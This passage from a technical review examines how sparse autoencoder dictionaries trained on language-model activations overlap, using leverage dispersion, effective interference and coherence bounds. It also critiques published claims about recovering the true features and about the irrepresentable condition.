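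Which training method produces more overlap also depends on the model. At the 90th percentile, the elastic net's atoms overlap about twice as much as TopK's on Pythia and about half as much on Llama. Chaudhry and colleagues mark the higher figure as better on Pythia and the lower figure as better on Llama. Low overlap does not indicate a good dictionary, since the trained decoder with the lowest maximum overlap, 0.585, belongs to an SAE that explains only 20% of the variance.

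### How evenly atoms share the dimensions

Borobia and colleagues measure a kind of overlap that a single pair can't dominate. They analysed 40 released matrices: 24 SAE decoders and 16 weight matrices from the feed-forward layers of a language model. Their measure starts from the leverage of each atom,

hᵢ = aᵢᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹aᵢ.

An atom's leverage lies between 0 and 1. It equals 1 when no combination of the other atoms can reproduce the atom, and it is small when many atoms point in similar directions. If the N atoms span the whole d-dimensional space, their leverages sum to d, so the average is d/N. Leverage can still vary from atom to atom, and Borobia and colleagues call this unevenness leverage dispersion.

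Leverage determines how well a linear readout can isolate an atom. Suppose a probe b estimates the weight of aᵢ by ⟨b, x⟩, scaled so that ⟨b, aᵢ⟩ = 1. Its squared inner products with all N atoms sum to bᵀDDᵀb, and the smallest value this can take under the scaling is 1/hᵢ. The atom itself accounts for 1 of that sum, so the squared crosstalk from the other atoms is at least 1/hᵢ − 1. Comparing the average over all atoms with the lowest average possible for any dictionary of that shape gives the ratio

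R = average of (1/hᵢ − 1) / (N/d − 1).

R equals 1 exactly when every atom has the same leverage. Random atoms have almost equal leverage, so an R near 1 is not evidence that training produced an efficient arrangement.

| Matrices | R | Leverage dispersion |
|---|---|---|
| 7 random dictionaries of matching shapes | 1.0000 to 1.0005 | 0.005 to 0.020 |
| SAEs trained on a randomly initialized model, 10 layers | 1.0038 to 1.0065 | 0.060 to 0.078 |
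| 40 released matrices | 1.0055 to 1.2018 | 0.090 to 0.469 |

The dispersion in the last column is the standard deviation of the leverages divided by their mean.

All 40 released matrices slightly exceed their random counterparts. The highest ratio, 1.2018, comes from layer 17 of Qwen3-8B, where the SAE has 65,536 atoms in 4,096 dimensions. Even the best linear readout there has 20% more squared crosstalk than the minimum. The root-mean-square crosstalk from one atom to another's readout is 0.0166, compared with a minimum of 0.0151. The last layer of the same model has a ratio of only 1.0178. Dictionary width matters much less than depth. On Pythia-160M, the ratio stays between 1.067 and 1.075 as the number of atoms grows sixteenfold.

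The research group EleutherAI trained the SAEs in the second row on a copy of the small model SmolLM2-135M that still had its random initial weights. The group's SAEs on the trained model, made with the same recipe and data, had a higher ratio at all ten layers. Borobia and colleagues conclude that the excess comes from what the model learned and not from fitting an SAE. That seems right for most of the excess, but the SAEs on the random model also have a slightly higher ratio than the random dictionaries, and the comparison covers only one pair of models.

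R measures how unevenly the atoms crowd the space, not how close they are to each other. If a dictionary lists every vector of an orthonormal basis twice, all leverages are 1/2 and R is 1, even though no method can tell the copies apart. If it lists half of the vectors once and the other half three times, R is 1.5. Both dictionaries have a coherence of 1. Dead atoms also affect R because they change the leverage of other atoms, even though they don't change what the SAE computes.

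Borobia and colleagues also calculate a sparsity at which there is certain to be an atom for which every affine rule fails. An affine rule compares one weighted sum of coordinates with a cutoff. The released matrices reach this point at k between 13 and 45, with 4 to 40 fewer active atoms than random dictionaries of the same shape. They stress that this is a worst case and does not describe typical use. At the sparsities people use, the same test also rules out nearly every atom of a random dictionary, even though most codes over random dictionaries are easy to recover.

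### Overlap between atoms that are active together

Whether two similar atoms cause trouble depends on how often they are active together, which neither cosines nor leverages measure. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, therefore define the effective interference of two atoms as

Iᵢⱼ = ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩ · E[zᵢzⱼ],

where the second factor is the average product of their weights over the data. Two atoms at cosine 0.9 that are never active together have zero interference. If both are active with weight 1 on 1% of points, the interference is 0.009, the same as for a pair at cosine 0.1 that is active together on 9% of points. Adding up these terms over all ordered pairs, along with the average squared weight of each atom, gives the average squared length of the reconstruction. A positive term therefore means that two atoms reinforce each other, and a negative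 one that they partly cancel.

Costa and Tolooshams trained four kinds of SAE on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, with 16,384 atoms and k = 40. In the most constrained version, the encoder and decoder share unit-length directions and the encoder has no bias. As it trained, the total squared overlap between its atoms rose while the total squared effective interference fell from its peak. Their explanation is that a gradient step on a point with two active atoms pushes those atoms towards perpendicular. Pairs that are rarely active together get few such steps and can stay close. Judged by a global overlap score, this dictionary would seem to get worse during training, even though the overlaps that affected its reconstructions were shrinking.

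In the more common design, however, where the encoder has its own directions, pairs of atoms with large weights on the same points tend to have positive cosines. The absolute values of the interference terms sum to 40–50% of the squared length of the reconstruction, and their net contribution is about 15–25%. The encoder direction for each atom in such a pair is nearly perpendicular to the other atom, which prevents much of the resulting confusion between them, as in Garg and colleagues' construction with nearly parallel atoms.

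In these SAEs, similar atoms are often active together, which is discouraging for the guarantees that allow overlap when similar atoms exclude each other. But part of the effect may have a simpler cause. The SAE that Costa and Tolooshams analyse has no decoder offset, so unless the activations are centred first, the atoms must also reproduce the average activation. Atoms that each supply part of that average would have positive cosines with one another.

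### Why related features might cluster

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows that overlap can help when features occur together. The classical theory treats overlap as harmful, so it gives no reason for a model to give related features similar directions. The paper's experiments use features that are known exactly. Each data point records which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage of Wikipedia text, and a small autoencoder has to compress that list into m numbers and then restore it.

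The autoencoder assigns each word i a direction wᵢ, whose length can vary, and estimates whether the word is present as

f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ fⱼ + bᵢ), summing over j ≠ i,

where fⱼ is 1 if word j is present and 0 otherwise, bᵢ is a learned bias, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The sum is interference from other words. If the words are unrelated, it is noise, and the best arrangement keeps inner products small or negative so that the ReLU can remove them.

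Suppose two words always appear together. The autoencoder can give both the same direction with length 1/√2. Each word then contributes 1/2 to its own estimate and 1/2 to the other's, which restores both exactly. This uses one dimension instead of two, and the squared lengths add up to 1 instead of 2. More generally, if the word counts vary along only m independent directions, the squared lengths can total m, whereas keeping the words separate and filtering out interference requires a total of about 10,000. Weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights, therefore favours the overlapping arrangement.

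The results fit this account. With m = 200, the word directions formed clusters such as sports terms and personal names. The clusters weakened at m = 800 and reappeared when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. Context also helped the autoencoder reconstruct individual words. In 81% of the validation passages containing "Beatles", it reconstructed the word better with the rest of the passage than when the word stood alone.

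Correlation alone does not produce overlap. In a smaller experiment with 12 correlated features, Prieto and colleagues found a circle of overlapping directions when m was below 6, opposite pairs when it was between 6 and 10, and perpendicular directions at 12. A language model has a tight bottleneck and is usually trained with weight decay, so the overlapping arrangement is plausible there. But results from a one-layer autoencoder can't establish how strong the effect is in a language model, which also has to compute with its features.

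If features cluster because they occur together, the clusters make recovery harder. Words such as "December" and "Christmas" would have similar directions and also tend to be active together, whereas the theorems for random supports assume that an atom's direction is unrelated to which other atoms are active.

### Training for less overlap

Researchers can also reduce overlap deliberately. Miller and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained SAE with 65,536 atoms for the language model Gemma 2 2B, using their penalty on squared cosines. They then froze the decoder, inserted the SAE halfway through the model, and fine-tuned the model around it on mathematics problems. A stronger penalty reduced overlap without significantly changing accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions.

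The less-overlapping atoms were also easier to manipulate. In 3,960 tests, Miller and colleagues turned off an atom for one first name and added the atom for another. The new name appeared in the answer 74.9% of the time with the strongest penalty, compared with 62.2% without one. Two measures of side effects were slightly better with the strongest penalty than with none, but worse with both weaker penalties.

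A model can therefore work with a less overlapping dictionary after some fine-tuning. This is weak evidence about the features it had before, because the fine-tuning changed the model to suit the dictionary. The penalty may also miss near-duplicates, because each step applies it to 1,024 randomly chosen atoms and so includes any particular pair in only about one step in 4,096.

### A learned decoder is not the true dictionary

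Coherence guarantees would be useful here because they give conditions under which an SAE can be trusted to find the true atoms. But applying them requires knowing the coherence of those atoms, and the only available estimate comes from the SAE itself. If training has failed, that estimate may be too high or too low.

The table lists some errors whose effects are easy to calculate. Several come from the results described earlier, from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg and from Dorrell.

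| What the SAE learns | Cosine between true atoms | Cosine measured on the decoder |
|---|---|---|
| The same atom twice | no second atom | 1 |
| One atom in place of two similar ones | 0.9 | no pair left to measure |
| Two atoms for a parent and its two children | 0 | 0.5 |
| A spare atom for the sum of two others | 0 | 0.71 between the spare atom and each original |
| A child that never appears without its parent, with the parent's direction removed | 0.9 | 0 |

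In the last case, the reconstruction is still perfect, so it gives no sign of the mistake.

Overlap can also arise when an SAE splits one continuous feature into many atoms. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to judge the relative positions of 1,000 US cities. The network stored each city's two map coordinates along two directions, even though no cities were correlated in the training data. An SAE that used one atom for each small region of that map would have many overlapping atoms, all describing the same two coordinates.

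Effective interference has the same weakness, as Costa and Tolooshams acknowledge. Suppose an SAE splits one atom into two identical copies while the underlying feature stays the same. If the copies are always active together and share the weight equally, half of the squared length they contribute counts as positive interference. If only one is active at a time, the interference is zero, even though their cosine is still 1.

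In the Llama measurements, the maximum cosine ranged from 0.585 to 1.000 depending on the training method and k, although the activations always came from the same layer of the same model. At most one of those values can be the coherence of the model's features. Even with identical settings, matched atoms from two runs on Pythia-160M in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* had a mean cosine of only 0.80 to 0.87.

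This problem doesn't affect the 16 feed-forward matrices that Borobia and colleagues measured, because those matrices are part of the model. Each column is the direction that one neuron adds to the model's activations. But a single neuron often responds to several unrelated properties, so these columns are probably not the features researchers want to find.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, trained an SAE with 2,048 atoms on a language model's activations at the end of each reasoning step, looking for directions that correspond to behaviours such as checking earlier work. They state a theorem that any local optimum of training recovers the true dictionary if that dictionary's coherence is at most μ and k < c/μ for some constant c. To check these conditions, they measured the largest cosine between the learned atoms and reported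 that both held. This check is circular, because it assumes that the learned atoms match the true ones, which is what the theorem is meant to establish. They justify using the learned atoms on the grounds that reconstruction error was low.

The planted experiments showed that the error can be low even when the atoms are wrong. The check also needs a value for c, which the theorem does not give. The proof implies one, because its first step requires (2k − 1)μ < 1, the classical coherence bound. At μ = 0.2, that allows at most two active atoms. The same step assumes that all active weights are equal in size, and a later step compares the true dictionary with the alternatives but does not rule out other local optima. Zhang and colleagues also change the model's behaviour by adding or removing learned directions. Those experiments do not depend on the theorem, and they are better evidence that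 the directions are useful.

### Must the irrepresentable condition fail?

Chaudhry and colleagues claim that language-model dictionaries necessarily violate the irrepresentable condition because their features are highly collinear, but they do not compute the condition for any model. Overcompleteness alone does not guarantee a violation. For a random dictionary with the same shape as their Llama decoder and k = 128, the normal approximation used for SynthSAEBench predicts that the condition holds for more than 99% of supports. For the Pythia shape and k = 32, it predicts about 65%.

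A weaker version of the claim is true. If a decoder contains two identical atoms, the condition fails whenever only one of them is active, because the inactive copy gives a value of exactly 1. The maximum cosine of 1.000 in the Llama TopK decoders therefore suggests that some supports violate the condition. The number of such supports depends on how common close pairs are and how often both members are active together, and the published percentiles are not enough to determine it.

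Suppose that half of the 128 active atoms in the Llama TopK decoder each have one inactive neighbour, and that everything else is random. If each neighbour has cosine 0.44 with its active atom, the condition still holds for about 98% of supports. If the cosine is 0.9, about six neighbours violate the condition on a typical point, and almost no support satisfies it. Both cases are compatible with the reported 90th percentile of 0.44.

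Checking the condition on a sample of real supports would require only one least-squares problem per data point, followed by an inner product with each inactive atom. The result would show whether the Lasso can recover codes over that particular decoder. TopK encoders do not solve the Lasso problem, so whether they can recover the codes would remain unknown, as would the coherence of the model's own features.
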